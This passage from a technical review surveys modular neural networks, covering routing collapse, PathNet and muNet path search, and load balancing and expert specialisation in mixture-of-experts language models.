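| Everything sent to one module | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |

Spreading every rule evenly gives perfect scores for collapse, although no module has specialised at all.

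Another measure, adaptation, tests whether module use matches the frequency of the rules when some become more common. If the four rules make up 10, 20, 30 and 40 per cent of the data, a perfect router uses its modules in those proportions and scores 0. A router that still uses each module 25 per cent of the time is off by 15, 5, 5 and 15 percentage points, which add up to a score of 0.4.

### How far learned routing falls short

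The table shows how often each design had the lowest error. The shifted data had inputs with twice the variance and, for the sequence tasks, 30 positions. The figures for shifted data combine the paper's results for each kind of task, with the same weights as its overall figures for unshifted data.

| Network | Best on data like the training data | Best on shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Correct routing | 61.4% | 59.9% |
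| Rule-only router | 20.5% | 28.9% |
| Single network | 10.8% | 8.1% |
| Learned router | 7.3% | 3.1% |

The learned router comes last because correct routing usually does better on the tasks that suit modules. Compared only with the single network, the learned router did better 59.6 per cent of the time on unshifted data, though this rate varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Learned router beats single network | The same, on shifted data |
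|---|---|---|
| Two numbers, classification | 89.6% | 83.2% |
| Two numbers, regression | 76.8% | 100% |
| Attention, classification | 69.6% | 76.4% |
| Attention, regression | 51.6% | 44.4% |
| Recurrent, classification | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| Recurrent, regression | 13.6% | 5.6% |

In recurrent regression, the learned router nearly always did worse than a network with no modules, while correct routing was the best of the four designs in 77.6 per cent of comparisons on unshifted data. A modular design can therefore work very well for a task even when training a router for it gives poor results.

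In attention regression on shifted data, however, the rule-only router performed best more often than correct routing did (42.4 per cent of the time versus 34.4 per cent).

With only a few rules, the single network often did as well as the modular ones and sometimes better. As the number of rules grew, correct routing helped more and the learned routers fell further behind it. In recurrent classification, for example, error rates across all designs and sizes were roughly 1 to 2 per cent with two rules and roughly 5 to 25 per cent with 32.

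Collapse and poor specialisation also got worse as the number of rules grew. The rule-only router collapsed less than the fully learned one, but Mittal and colleagues found that it specialised only marginally better. Irrelevant information in the input therefore explains only part of the problem. Even a router that sees only the label has to learn its choices while the modules are still changing, which also made early routing networks unstable.

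### Limits of the test

Every rule in these results appears in training, and the shifted data only make the numbers larger or the sequences longer. Mittal and colleagues call these shifts very simple. They suggest withholding some combinations of rules as a harder test, but didn't try it. They also didn't test whether a network could learn a new rule from a few examples.

The test is designed to have as many modules as rules, with modules suited to the kind of computation the rules need. Real data rarely divide this clearly. A network trained on several collections of photographs could divide its work by collection, by type of object or by features such as wheels and wings, and it isn't obvious which would be best.

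The specialisation measures also reward only one kind of division. Suppose three rules are y = x₁, y = x₂ and y = 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂. A soft router could handle the last rule perfectly by blending the modules for the other two in equal parts. The measures would penalise this, although it is a sensible way to reuse modules.

Another limit is that all the learned routers used soft routing, whereas correct routing used one module per input. The comparison therefore changes both whether routing is learned and how many modules are trained on each example. The experiments included neither learned hard routing nor load balancing, so they can't show how far the methods used in current language models would close the gap. In a preprint of the paper, Mittal and colleagues also note that they did not tune the training settings.

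Training used fresh examples at every step, which rules out ordinary overfitting. With limited data, the right modules might help more, but a flexible router could learn to fit noise.

### Other searches for the right modules

Earlier work had found that ordinary training doesn't readily produce reusable parts. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) searched trained networks for subsets of weights that perform particular functions. It found some responsible for recognising a single class of image, but the modules in typical networks generally did not support new combinations. One explanation it offers is that the same weights have to both transform information and direct it to the right place, and standard networks have no tendency to separate these jobs.

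Boopathy and colleagues developed their modular learning rule partly in response to the 2022 results. On the sine-wave task, the rule did nearly as well as giving the modules the true directions to look in. Better starting points can therefore remove most of the gap between learned and correct modules, at least on that task and in a network without a router.

People can also help by controlling what each module receives. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, networks with a separate module for each input did better outside the training data, and their modules learned the correct component functions, apart from differences of scale. In the theory from *On The Specialization of Neural Modules*, separation matters because a module fails to specialise if it receives any information from outside its own part of the task. Soft routing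 makes it hard to keep such information out, since every module learns a little from every example.

Supplying the right labels doesn't help every design. In *More Experts, Worse Dynamics*, Pandey (2026) trained small networks to predict the next value in a series that was first chaotic, then oscillating, then mostly noise. The router had to infer the current phase without a label. It sent most inputs to one expert, even though it had been taught the correct phases at the start of training. Teaching it the phases throughout training gave an error of 0.02294, higher than the 0.02001 for a single expert. The error fell by 65 per cent in the chaotic phase but rose by 65 per cent in the oscillating phase and 17 per cent in the noisy one.

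This network blended the experts' internal update rules before applying them, which can destroy the behaviour each expert would produce alone. For example, averaging an update that leaves a signal unchanged with one that rotates it by 90 degrees shrinks the signal by 29 per cent at each step, so an oscillation soon dies out. Even with the labels, the network used only two distinct experts for the three phases. These two problems make it a weaker test than the fixed, correct routing used in 2022.

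Accurate predictions don't guarantee that each expert has learned the right part, either. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Sparse Routing Help?*, analyse data generated by a known number of experts. With n examples, the error of the combined prediction shrinks roughly as √(log n / n), however similar the experts are. Their bound on the error of the individual experts multiplies this by

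Δ^−(2K − 2),

where Δ is the difference between the two most similar experts and K is the number that run on each input. If Δ halves, the bound grows 64-fold when four experts run, but only fourfold when two run. With one expert, Δ drops out of the bound altogether.

This suggests that hard routing could make the experts easier to recover than the soft routing Mittal and colleagues tested. But the theorem assumes that training finds the best fit, and the routers of 2022 did not find it. The sparse bounds also cover each expert only on the inputs where it runs, so an accurate network might still divide one rule among several experts. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the real errors grow as fast as their bounds.

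### More experts without better accuracy

In *Routing Collapse in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts* (November 2026), Hussamuddin and Fayyaz found no clear gain in accuracy from more varied routing. They trained two versions of a network with seven experts, soft routing and no load balancing to recognise anger, sadness, excitement or a neutral state from a person's words, voice and movements. One version blended the three kinds of information directly. The other first updated each kind using the other two, which changed the input to both the router and the experts.

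The researchers measured the effective number of experts as e raised to the entropy of the router's weights for each example. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 give two effective experts, while 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. The change raised the average from 1.88 to 3.25. Accuracy went from 66.5 to 67.8 per cent, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

With six runs of each version, the experiment can't rule out a gain of a few percentage points, though a gain of more than about seven points is unlikely. Accuracy in the original version ranged from 58.2 to 71.6 per cent depending only on the random starting point. The routing figures come from three runs of each version. In the original version, the most accurate of these three runs was also the most collapsed, with 1.53 effective experts and three experts that were never the router's top choice.

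The effective number of experts is a poor guide to specialisation because it describes each example separately. Each example in the 2022 experiments uses one module, so correct routing would score 1, but so would a router that sends everything to the same module. A confident router does not necessarily have a problem either. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) explains that routing becomes decisive once one expert has even a slight advantage on a token, because training shifts weight towards that expert.

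Using all the modules equally doesn't guarantee a good division of work either. Suppose a router with four modules chooses between them by the signs of x₁ and x₂. It gives one module a probability of 1 for every example and uses each module a quarter of the time. It would get the best possible score on the entropy penalty that Rossigneux and Haroun used to encourage specialisation. Yet every module would have to learn all four rules, because the signs of x₁ and x₂ have nothing to do with which rule applies.

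*From Task Mixtures to Specialized Experts* (2026) proves that using experts equally conflicts with specialisation whenever some tasks are more common than others. If one task makes up 70 per cent of the data and three others make up 10 per cent each, four equally used experts must each take 25 per cent. At most two can work exclusively on the common task, covering 50 of its 70 percentage points, so at least 20 points must go to experts that also handle other tasks.

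Even a router that separates inputs sensibly won't improve accuracy if the experts all do the same thing. In the emotion study, the new version sent the four emotions mainly to three different experts, whereas the original sent three of the emotions to the same expert. Hussamuddin and Fayyaz suggest that the experts still hadn't learned complementary skills. The training set contained only 3,838 examples, so an even split would leave each expert with about 550.

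One way to test this explanation is ablation, which means disabling part of a network and measuring what it can no longer do. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) uses ablation to check whether the modules it identifies in trained networks perform separate functions. In the emotion network, researchers could disable the expert that receives most angry examples. If accuracy fell for anger and hardly changed for the other emotions, that expert would have a specialised function. If the remaining experts recognised anger just as well, the router's choice of expert would make little difference.

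## PathNet and muNet: evolving a path for each task

A program can avoid training a router by searching for a good path for each task and storing it under the task's name. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues tried this with small networks at Google DeepMind in *PathNet* (2017). From 2022, Andrea Gesmundo and Jeff Dean took the idea much further at Google with a series of systems called muNet. Both projects find paths by evolutionary search, then freeze the weights on each finished path so that later training can't change them.

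### How PathNet evolves a path

Fernando and colleagues imagined many users training one giant network, each on a different task. Their experiments were much smaller and covered two tasks at a time. The network for handwritten digits has three layers of ten modules, and a path uses up to three modules per layer. The network adds up the outputs of the active modules in each layer and passes the sum to the active modules in the next. Each task has its own final layer, which produces the answer.

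A path is a list of nine module numbers, such as 2, 5 and 9 in the first layer, 1, 4 and 7 in the second, and 3, 6 and 8 in the third. About 1.7 million paths use three different modules in every layer. The search works like this:

1. The program creates 64 random paths for task A.
2. It picks two of them and trains each one briefly by gradient descent, on 50 batches of 16 images.
3. The path that classified more of its images correctly wins, and a copy of it replaces the loser.
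4. The program mutates the copy. Each of the nine numbers has a 1 in 9 chance of moving up or down by as much as 2, so about one module changes per copy.
5. The contests continue until a path classifies almost every training image correctly.
6. The program freezes the modules on the best path, resets all other weights to random values and creates 64 new paths for task B.

Copying a path copies only its list of module numbers. The weights stay in the modules, so training one path through module 5 also changes every other path that uses it. Paths for task B can use the output of frozen modules but can't change their weights.

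Without the reset in step 6, PathNet transferred no better than fine-tuning, which continues training task A's path on task B.

For video games, 64 copies of the program play in parallel, each with its own path. After ten games, each copy compares its total score with those of 20 others and adopts a mutated version of the best path if that path scored higher than its own. In this version, the frozen path from the first video game stays active while the program learns the second, so the search only determines what to add to it.

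### Where PathNet's transfer worked and failed

In the digit tasks, the network had to tell two digits apart in very noisy images. Learning two such tasks in a row took 167 generations on average with PathNet, 195 with separate networks and 229 with fine-tuning. These totals include the first task, where there is nothing to transfer yet, and the comparison networks had fixed paths, so some of the gain may come from the search for paths rather than from transfer.

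PathNet did not learn faster on pairs of tasks that shared more modules. Fernando and colleagues suggest that it shares modules only when doing so helps, but the result would be the same if sharing made little difference.

A cleaner comparison used PathNet for both tasks and showed that training on the first helped with the second. After a fixed amount of training, PathNet recognised 25.5 per cent of house numbers when it learned them first and 35.7 per cent when it had already trained on photographs of objects. Its accuracy on the photographs rose from 35.3 to 39.8 per cent when it learned them second. The networks were too small to do either task well.

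The game experiments measured the average score during training on a second game, divided by the score of a fixed-path network that started from scratch. A ratio above 1 means earlier training helped. The Atari tests paired three first games with twelve second games, and the Labyrinth tests used three games set in a 3D world. In each set, one pair raised PathNet's average considerably, so the table also gives the averages without that pair.

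| Games | PathNet | Fine-tuning | PathNet, without its best pair | Fine-tuning, without the same pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari, 36 pairs | 1.33 | 1.16 | 1.17 | 1.05 |
| Labyrinth, 6 pairs | 1.26 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

On Atari, PathNet scored 6.86 on Robotank after River Raid, and it still leads fine-tuning when that pair is excluded. But it did worse than training from scratch in 11 of the 36 pairs, compared with 16 for fine-tuning. It did badly on Star Gunner after all three first games, with ratios between 0.25 and 0.50. The comparison also favours PathNet, because the figures come from each method's best run and the researchers tried 243 combinations of settings for PathNet but only 45 for the comparison networks.

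The Labyrinth average depends almost entirely on one pair of games. PathNet scored 2.95 on a game about reaching a melon after learning to collect apples and avoid lemons in another. Transfer from either of these games to a laser-tag game failed, with ratios of 0.85 and 0.53. On the apples-and-lemons game, PathNet scored 1.10 without any earlier game and 1.05 or 1.15 with one, so evolving paths helped there but transfer added almost nothing.

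### muNet: starting from a trained model

*muNet* (Gesmundo and Dean, 2022) begins with a vision Transformer already trained on a large collection of photographs, called the root model. Its modules are whole layers, and a path is a complete model that ends in an output layer for one task. Unlike PathNet, muNet can create new modules.

The program works on one task at a time. It starts with the root model and the best model for each earlier task, then repeats three steps.

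1. It picks a parent, considering the highest-scoring model first. The chance of accepting a model halves with each child it has already produced for this task, so the search moves on from a good model that keeps producing poor children.
2. It makes a child by applying random mutations, each with a 10 per cent chance.
3. It trains the child on the task and scores it on validation images, which it holds back from training. It discards any child that fails to beat its parent.

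After several generations, the program keeps only the best model for the task and moves to the next task. It can return to earlier tasks and search again.

The program can make four kinds of mutation. It can clone a layer, which gives the child its own copy to train, while layers that aren't cloned stay frozen and shared with the parent. It can also insert an adapter, a pair of small layers that has no effect until training changes it. It can remove the top Transformer layer, which saves weights and computation. Finally, it can change a training setting, such as the learning rate or how much to vary the brightness of the images.

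The score can reward sharing as well as accuracy:

score = q × s^(a / r),

where q is accuracy on the validation images, r is the number of weights in the root model and s is a number up to 1 that sets the penalty for size. The count a divides each weight by the number of tasks that use it. Suppose the root has 100 million weights and s is 0.9. A child that clones every layer and reaches 90 per cent accuracy scores 0.90 × 0.9, or 0.81. Another child has 10 million weights of its own and shares 90 million with nine other tasks, so a is 10 + 9 = 19 million. With 88 per cent accuracy it scores about 0.86 and wins.

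Gesmundo and Dean tested muNet on eight written-character recognition tasks and on a more varied set of ten image tasks, such as identifying flowers, aircraft and traffic signs. The table compares muNet with full fine-tuning, which trains a separate copy of the root model for each task. These muNet runs had no size penalty. A core-hour is one hour of work by one TPU core.

| Tasks | Method | Accuracy | Weights per task | Core-hours |
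|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 character sets | Full fine-tuning | 81.5% | 1.53 million | 4.9 |
| 8 character sets | muNet, fixed settings | 88.6% | 1.27 million | 4.8 |
| 8 character sets | muNet | 91.4% | 1.20 million | 5.0 |
| 10 varied tasks | Full fine-tuning | 80.8% | 85.9 million | 185 |
| 10 varied tasks | muNet, fixed settings | 82.3% | 55.0 million | 181 |
| 10 varied tasks | muNet | 83.2% | 45.0 million | 185 |

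Some of muNet's lead comes from adjusting its training settings, which were fixed for the fine-tuned models. When muNet's settings are fixed too, its lead on the varied tasks falls from 2.4 points to 1.5.

The researchers matched fine-tuning's compute to muNet's by training eight copies of the model per task and keeping the best. Training a single copy would have taken about an eighth of the compute. On the varied tasks, muNet used that compute to train 128 candidates per task, each for a sixteenth as long as a fine-tuned copy.

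Layers trained on ImageNet, a large, general set of photographs, helped every other task. Small specialised tasks such as flowers and aircraft used layers from several other tasks, but no other task used theirs.

### From ten tasks to 124

*An Evolutionary Approach to Dynamic Introduction of Tasks in Large-scale Multitask Learning* (Gesmundo and Dean, 2022) describes the next system, which covered 69 image tasks added in stages. The root model had 307 million weights, and the finished system had 13.1 billion. The system is sparse, with each task using 2.3 per cent of the weights, or about 300 million. Processing an image therefore takes about as much computation as running the root model. The system saves storage rather than computation, because 69 separate copies of the root model would need 21.2 billion weights.

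Building the system took about 18,400 core-hours on two generations of TPU. After the first stage, it ran on the Pathways software, so the proposal and the software were briefly used together. It reached 86.7 per cent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 85.3 per cent for fine-tuning the same root model. On CIFAR-10, it scored 99.49 per cent, then the best reported result for a model trained only on public data.

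One of the 69 tasks comes close to the kind of reuse Dean had hoped for. The system had to estimate the distance to the nearest vehicle after training on 800 labelled street scenes. The search built a path from layers trained to estimate the distance to the nearest object and layers trained to count vehicles. This path reached 81.9 per cent, against 79.9 per cent for fine-tuning, without using the model trained on a larger version of the same task. But the earlier tasks used the same collection of street scenes, so the system had to learn to answer a new question about familiar pictures.

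*A Continual Development Methodology for Large-scale Multitask Dynamic ML Systems* (Gesmundo, 2022) added 55 tasks, for a total of 124. A new score also penalised computation, and the search could now use smaller images. On the first 69 tasks, these changes cut the average number of weights per task, previously about 220 million, by 21.7 per cent with no loss of accuracy. Adding the new tasks cut the average by another 14.5 per cent because their models shared more layers. The new tasks averaged 90.66 per cent accuracy after a single round of search.

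The improved method did not always save resources. On muNet's ten varied tasks, it raised accuracy from 83.2 to 85.2 per cent, but used 68.7 million weights per task and about 28 per cent more computation per image.

Previously, one program had worked through the tasks in turn. *A Multiagent Framework for the Asynchronous and Collaborative Extension of Multitask ML* (Gesmundo, 2022) gave each of the 124 tasks its own program and four TPU chips. To work together, the programs only had to read one another's finished models from disk, and in a small trial three of them ran on different kinds of hardware in different data centres. Running the programs in parallel made each round about 26 times faster. Sixteen more rounds tested roughly 32,000 candidate models in all, and average test accuracy rose from 90.50 to 90.65 per cent.

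### What freezing guarantees and what it costs

Freezing prevents forgetting. Suppose task A's path uses layers 1a, 2a and 3a, so its output depends only on the image and the weights in those layers. Task B can also use layer 1a, but its training updates only 2b and 3b, its own copies of the other two layers. The task label always selects the same path for task A, and later training never changes the weights on that path, so task A's output for any given image stays the same however many tasks are added.

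Knowing which layers learned from which data also helps with privacy. In a small trial, Gesmundo and Dean prevented every other task from using the layers trained on Telugu numerals, although the Telugu model could use layers from the other tasks. They could later remove what the system had learned from the private data by deleting those layers.

They also claim that the system is immune to negative transfer, in which unsuitable earlier training harms a new task, because the search selects the most useful layers. This guarantee is much weaker than the protection that freezing gives old tasks, since the search tests only a few of the possible models and the old layers may not suit a new task. On Caltech-101, a set of object photographs, the 69-task system reached 93.0 per cent, while fine-tuning the same root model gave 95.5.

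The first drawback of freezing is that old tasks don't improve when the system learns new ones. If task B develops a better version of layer 2a, task A keeps the old one until the program searches again. After the system had learned the 55 extra tasks, Gesmundo ran two more rounds of search, which found better models for 15 of the original 69 tasks by using layers from the new ones. Nine of those models drew on two or more new tasks.

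Searching again also weakens the protection slightly. The program replaces a model when a new one does better on validation images, but the new model may do worse on other images. In the 69-task experiment, CIFAR-100 accuracy fell from 94.75 to 94.67 per cent after five extra rounds, then rose again in later rounds.

The second problem is that the system grows as tasks are added. It had 0.66 billion weights with three tasks and 13.1 billion with 69, or about 190 million per task. At that rate, Dean's million tasks would need 190 trillion weights, though the number added per task was falling. PathNet has the opposite problem because its size is fixed. With ten modules per layer and three per path, it has room for three completely separate paths, and later tasks must rely mostly on frozen modules.

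The larger root model has 27 layers that a child can either clone or share, so a single parent allows 134 million combinations even before any settings change. Each further layer doubles that number. In the first stage of the 69-task experiment, a round of search tested 32 candidates. Gesmundo and Dean acknowledge that the possibilities grow exponentially, while the number of tests grows only linearly with computing power. Making small changes to a good starting model makes the search workable, but it also keeps the search close to existing models.

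### A path that depends on the task label

muNet's main limit is that someone has to name the task. Suppose a photograph arrives without a label. It could be a flower, a satellite image or a scan of a retina, and the system has a path for each, but nothing in it recognises which one to use. Running all 124 paths would produce 124 answers. Each path has to pick one of its own classes, so the flower path would name a flower even for a retina, and nothing in its training teaches it to reject the picture.

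muNet could do part of what Dean wanted in his flood example. It could start from the model that estimates the height of land, clone a few layers, train them on the 200 labelled photographs and keep the result if it scored well. But it would have to find the height model by trial and error. In the 69-task system, it considers earlier models for a new task in random order because it has no scores for them yet. Once the search ends, every flood photograph takes the same path, so a flat field gets as much computation as a steep valley full of buildings.

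muNet therefore has nothing that does the job of the routers in the Pathways proposal. It needs labelled examples to find a path and a task label to use it afterwards. Fernando and colleagues had left a related step to future work, which was to learn to choose paths from a description of the task.

*Multipath Agents for Modular Multitask ML Systems* (Gesmundo, 2023) added a router that adjusts to each image, though the task must still be named in advance. The experiment started with the frozen ImageNet path from the 124-task system and usually added two frozen paths from other tasks. A small trainable layer, called a connector, converted each extra path's output into ImageNet's classes. The router used the main path's output to set the weights for blending all three. The initial weights were 80 per cent for the main path and 10 per cent for each of the others.

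The combination scored 87.19 per cent on ImageNet, compared with 86.66 for the main path alone. When Gesmundo removed the router and added the outputs together, accuracy fell to 87.11 per cent, a drop small enough to be chance. Nearly all the gain therefore came from using more paths and training the connectors. The routing was also soft, so every selected path ran on every image.

Collapse also recurred in 8 of 10 runs with ordinary training, in which a path with a weight of 10 per cent passes only a tenth of the training signal to its connector. The main path is already good and the connectors start out producing zeros, so the router soon learns to ignore the connectors. Gesmundo prevented this by using the router's weights to calculate the answer but training every connector as if its weight were 1. However, a connector trained this way can't specialise in the images for which the router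 favours it.

Random search, rather than the router, chose which extra paths to include. About 100 paths were available, making nearly 5,000 possible pairs, but each search tested only 240 models. Requiring one extra path to be trained on a large set of plant and animal photographs raised accuracy to 87.26 per cent, though this gain, too, could be due to chance. Gesmundo expected random selection to work less well as the system grew.

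### Work since 2023

The muNet series appears to have ended with the 2023 system, but other researchers have continued to work on its two weak points, the slow search and the need for a label.

In *Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning*, Njupoun, Richards and colleagues (2026) replace the search with a calculation. They argue that freezing does not determine which parts of a network a new task needs. Their network runs several modules side by side and multiplies each unit's output by a number called a gate. The method sets each gate by measuring, on a few labelled examples, how well the unit's output matches what the next layer needs. The gate is exactly zero if the match is weaker than a threshold, and otherwise grows with the strength of the match.

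After learning to tell 3 from 4 and 5 from 6, the network can try to tell 3 from 6 by calculating new gates, without changing its weights. Njupoun and colleagues report that this works for new combinations on small image sets. The method needs no task label, but it needs labelled examples of each new combination. The network's shared weights keep changing while it learns a series of tasks, so the method reduces forgetting but doesn't rule it out.

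*DiPaCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2024) removed the need for a task label. It describes a language model with 256 paths of 150 million weights each, whose router uses the first 32 tokens of a document to choose a path. The Google DeepMind project took the word "path" from Dean's 2021 post, and Andrei Rusu worked on both DiPaCo and PathNet.

The researchers first group documents by similarity and train one path on each group. They then run all the paths on a separate set of documents and train a simple classifier to predict from a document's opening tokens which path will do best on it. This classifier becomes the router and sorts the documents again. Because the paths don't change while the router is learning, the method avoids much of the instability of training both together.

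DiPaCo also does not freeze its modules. Paths that share a module train their own copies of it for a few hundred steps, and the system then combines the changes. A shared module can therefore keep learning from every path that uses it, but one path's training may harm another. DiPaCo predicted text as well as a dense model with 1.3 billion weights and took 45 per cent less time to train. The test documents came from the same web collection as the training documents, so the result shows a gain in efficiency but not whether the router could handle a new kind of task.

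## Mixture-of-experts language models: routing each token

Unlike DiPaCo, most large sparse language models route each token separately. They follow the design that Shazeer and colleagues published in 2017, which is much more widely used than any other form of learned routing.

### How the router and the experts learn together

The 2017 language model had two recurrent layers with a layer of experts between them. Gradient descent trained the router and the experts on the same error, without the rewards that the early routing networks used. If y is the layer's blended output and δ is the slope of the error with respect to y, then

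slope for expert i's output = g_i δ

slope for expert i's router score = g_i δ (f_i(x) − y).

Suppose the router gives weights of 0.73 and 0.27 to two experts that output 10 and 20. The blend is 12.7, and the right answer is 15. With squared error, δ is 2 × (12.7 − 15), or about −4.6. The slopes for the two scores are then about +9.1 and −9.1. Training moves each score against its slope, so the router will give expert 2 more weight on similar tokens. Both experts also learn to output larger numbers, but the training signal to expert 1's output is 2.7 times as strong because its weight is larger.

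Experts that the router uses heavily improve faster, which leads the router to use them even more. To keep the router from relying on only a few experts, Shazeer and colleagues started all its weights at zero, so that random noise alone determined the first choices, and added penalties for uneven use.

Each expert also received too few tokens for the chips to work efficiently, so the researchers pooled the tokens from all the chips and kept only one copy of each expert. With 16 chips, each expert then gets 16 times as many tokens.

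### What the extra experts bought

The clearest test kept the computation per word almost constant and changed only the total number of experts. Every model in the table used four experts per word and trained on about 829 million words of news. Lower perplexity is better.

| Experts | Weights, excluding the input and output tables | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 million | 45.0 |
| 32 | 38 million | 39.7 |
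| 256 | 273 million | 35.7 |
| 1,024 | 1.1 billion | 34.6 |
| 4,096 | 4.3 billion | 34.1 |

The largest of these models slightly beat the best earlier result after the same number of passes through the data. It used 6 per cent as much computation per word but stored 28 times as many weights.

The last fourfold increase in experts helped very little, but extra capacity is more useful when there is more text to learn from. On a larger collection of 100 billion words, perplexity kept falling up to 65,536 experts, where it was 39 per cent lower than that of a dense model using similar computation. It rose slightly at 131,072 experts.

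In translation, the sparse models beat Google's dense system while using less than half the computation per word. On BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations, they scored 40.56 from English to French and 26.03 from English to German, compared with 39.22 and 24.91 for the dense system.

A test on twelve language pairs gives more direct evidence about transfer and interference. A single dense model trained on all twelve did worse than twelve separate models. One sparse model beat the shared dense model on 11 pairs and the separate models on 8. But it had 8.7 billion weights, while each dense model had 278 million, so the gain may come from its larger size rather than from routing conflicting languages to different experts. On English to Korean, it did worse than the shared dense model, apparently because training repeated a small number of examples too often.

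### Keeping the experts busy

Without any balancing penalty, the busiest of 256 experts received almost 18 times the average load, and perplexity was 39.8. That is no better than the balanced model with 32 experts. The original penalties measured how much the experts' total weights and loads varied. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, replaced them with a simpler one that many later models adopted:

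penalty = α N Σ f_i P_i.

N is the number of experts, f_i is the fraction of tokens that expert i receives, P_i is the average probability the router gives expert i, and α, which was 0.01, sets the strength of the penalty.

| | Expert 1 | Experts 2, 3 and 4, each | N Σ f_i P_i | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | f = 0.25, P = 0.25 | f = 0.25, P = 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.0100 |
| Unbalanced | f = 0.70, P = 0.55 | f = 0.10, P = 0.15 | 1.72 | 0.0172 |

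The fraction f_i is computed by counting, so it has no useful slope. Training acts through P_i instead, and the penalty's slope with respect to P_i is α N f_i. In the unbalanced case, this slope is 0.028 for expert 1 and 0.004 for each of the others, so the penalty pushes hardest against the busiest expert.

Switch also sends each token to just one expert. The router can still learn because Switch applies softmax to all the scores before it selects an expert. In the four-expert example at the start, expert 1 would keep its weight of 0.64, which changes with the scores.

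#### Capacity limits

A penalty only encourages balance. Google's chips need to know the size of every computation in advance, so GShard, a translation model that Lepikhin and colleagues published in 2020, also put a hard limit on how many tokens each expert could take. Switch used the same idea:

capacity = (tokens in the batch / number of experts) × capacity factor.

With 1,024 tokens, eight experts and a capacity factor of 1.25, each expert has room for 160 tokens. If the router sends 200 to one expert, 40 skip the layer and continue unchanged to the next. With a larger capacity factor, fewer tokens skip the layer, but more reserved space may stay empty. Fedus and colleagues found that usually under 1 per cent of tokens skipped the layer.

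Their model with 128 experts reached a chosen level of accuracy after 62.8 hours of training. The fastest version that used two experts per token took 68.7 hours, and a larger dense model took 131.1 hours on the same number of chips.

#### Letting experts choose tokens

For some of their translation models, Shazeer and colleagues selected tokens for each expert instead of experts for each token. If a batch has 1,000 tokens, a layer has ten experts and each token should get two on average, each expert receives the 200 tokens that score highest for it. Every expert processes the same number of tokens, but one token may go to five experts and another to none. In 2022 Yanqi Zhou and colleagues developed this idea into a full method called expert choice.

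Choosing a token's experts based partly on the other tokens in the batch is awkward for a model that writes text, because some of those tokens don't exist yet. To avoid this, the 2017 models learned a minimum score for each expert during training, then used those thresholds to choose experts for new text.

#### Adjusting the scores directly

A penalty for uneven use of experts changes the same weights that are supposed to reduce prediction errors, so the two goals can conflict. In 2024, researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek avoided most of this conflict by adding a correction to each expert's score. The router selects experts using the corrected scores but blends their outputs using the original ones. After each training step, the program lowers the correction for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones.

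Suppose only two experts can run, and a token's second and third best experts score 0.70 and 0.65. The second is overloaded and the third is underused. With the step size of 0.001 given in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the gap closes by 0.002 per step, and the third expert replaces the second after 26 steps.

Kimi K3 uses a version called Quantile Balancing. According to *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), it calculates the corrections from the distribution of gaps between router scores, so there is no step size to choose.

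### Equal load against specialisation

Equal loads conflict with specialisation when some subjects are more common than others, but how strongly depends on whether the system measures balance within each document or across a batch. Suppose a layer has four experts and a document consists entirely of computer code. Balancing loads within that document would spread the code evenly over all four. Balancing over a batch with equal amounts of code, law, poetry and recipes would allow each expert to handle one subject. Li notes that Alibaba's Qwen3-235B balances over the whole batch. DeepSeek-V4 still penalises imbalance within a sequence, but the penalty's strength is only 0.0001.

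Wang, Xu and colleagues argue in *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) that models naturally concentrate their work in a few experts and that balancing penalties may hold back performance. The 2017 experiments give little support to this view. Removing the penalties made the model much worse, while increasing them from 0.01 to 1 left perplexity at 35.7. But that model had only one layer of experts, so the penalties might still hurt performance in a deeper network.

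### The open models of 2026

Recent open models divide each layer into many small experts. If a layer has eight experts and uses two per token, there are 28 possible selections. Splitting each expert into four gives 32 small ones, and using eight of them takes about the same computation but allows 10.5 million selections. Many models also have shared experts, which should keep the other experts from each learning the same material, although Qwen3-235B works without one.

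These figures come from the developers' own reports. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the design of A.X K2, which the South Korean company SK Telecom developed.

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Total weights | Active per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 896 | 16 | 2 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion |
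| A.X K2 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 688 billion | 33 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 256 | 6 | 1 | 284 billion | 13 billion |

The number of experts has grown quickly. *Kimi K2* (2025) reports that Moonshot's previous design had 384 experts per layer and 1 trillion weights, of which 32 billion were active. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), an engineer's blog post, says Moonshot found that adding experts at fixed computation consistently lowered prediction error. Moonshot puts Kimi K3's improvement in scaling efficiency at about 2.5 times, according to *Kimi K3*, but this figure includes the effects of changes to attention, training and data as well as the sparser design.

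*DeepSeek-V4* describes sudden jumps in error during training, which the developers traced to extreme values in the expert layers. Routing seemed to make those values worse. It helped to choose experts using a slightly older copy of the network's weights, while using the current weights for everything else. This added about 20 per cent to training time while it was running, so the system switched it on only after a jump. DeepSeek's researchers don't fully understand why it works. The method resembles that of Kirsch and colleagues in 2018, who held the paths fixed while the modules trained. DeepSeek's researchers also limited the size of values inside the experts.

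### What the experts specialise in

In 2017, the experts looked easy to understand. Shazeer and colleagues listed the words that received the highest weights from three of the 2,048 experts in a translation model. One expert handled words such as "researchers" and "innovation", another handled words for speed, and a third handled the word "a" in phrases such as "plays a central". Shazeer told Patel in 2025 that he remembered an expert for words about cylindrical objects.

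These examples are real, but they are only the tokens each expert handled with its highest weights. An expert whose top tokens include "rapid" and "swiftly" might still process mostly unrelated words. A readable list of inputs also doesn't show what an expert does with them. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) therefore measures separately which tokens an expert receives and which words its output makes more likely.

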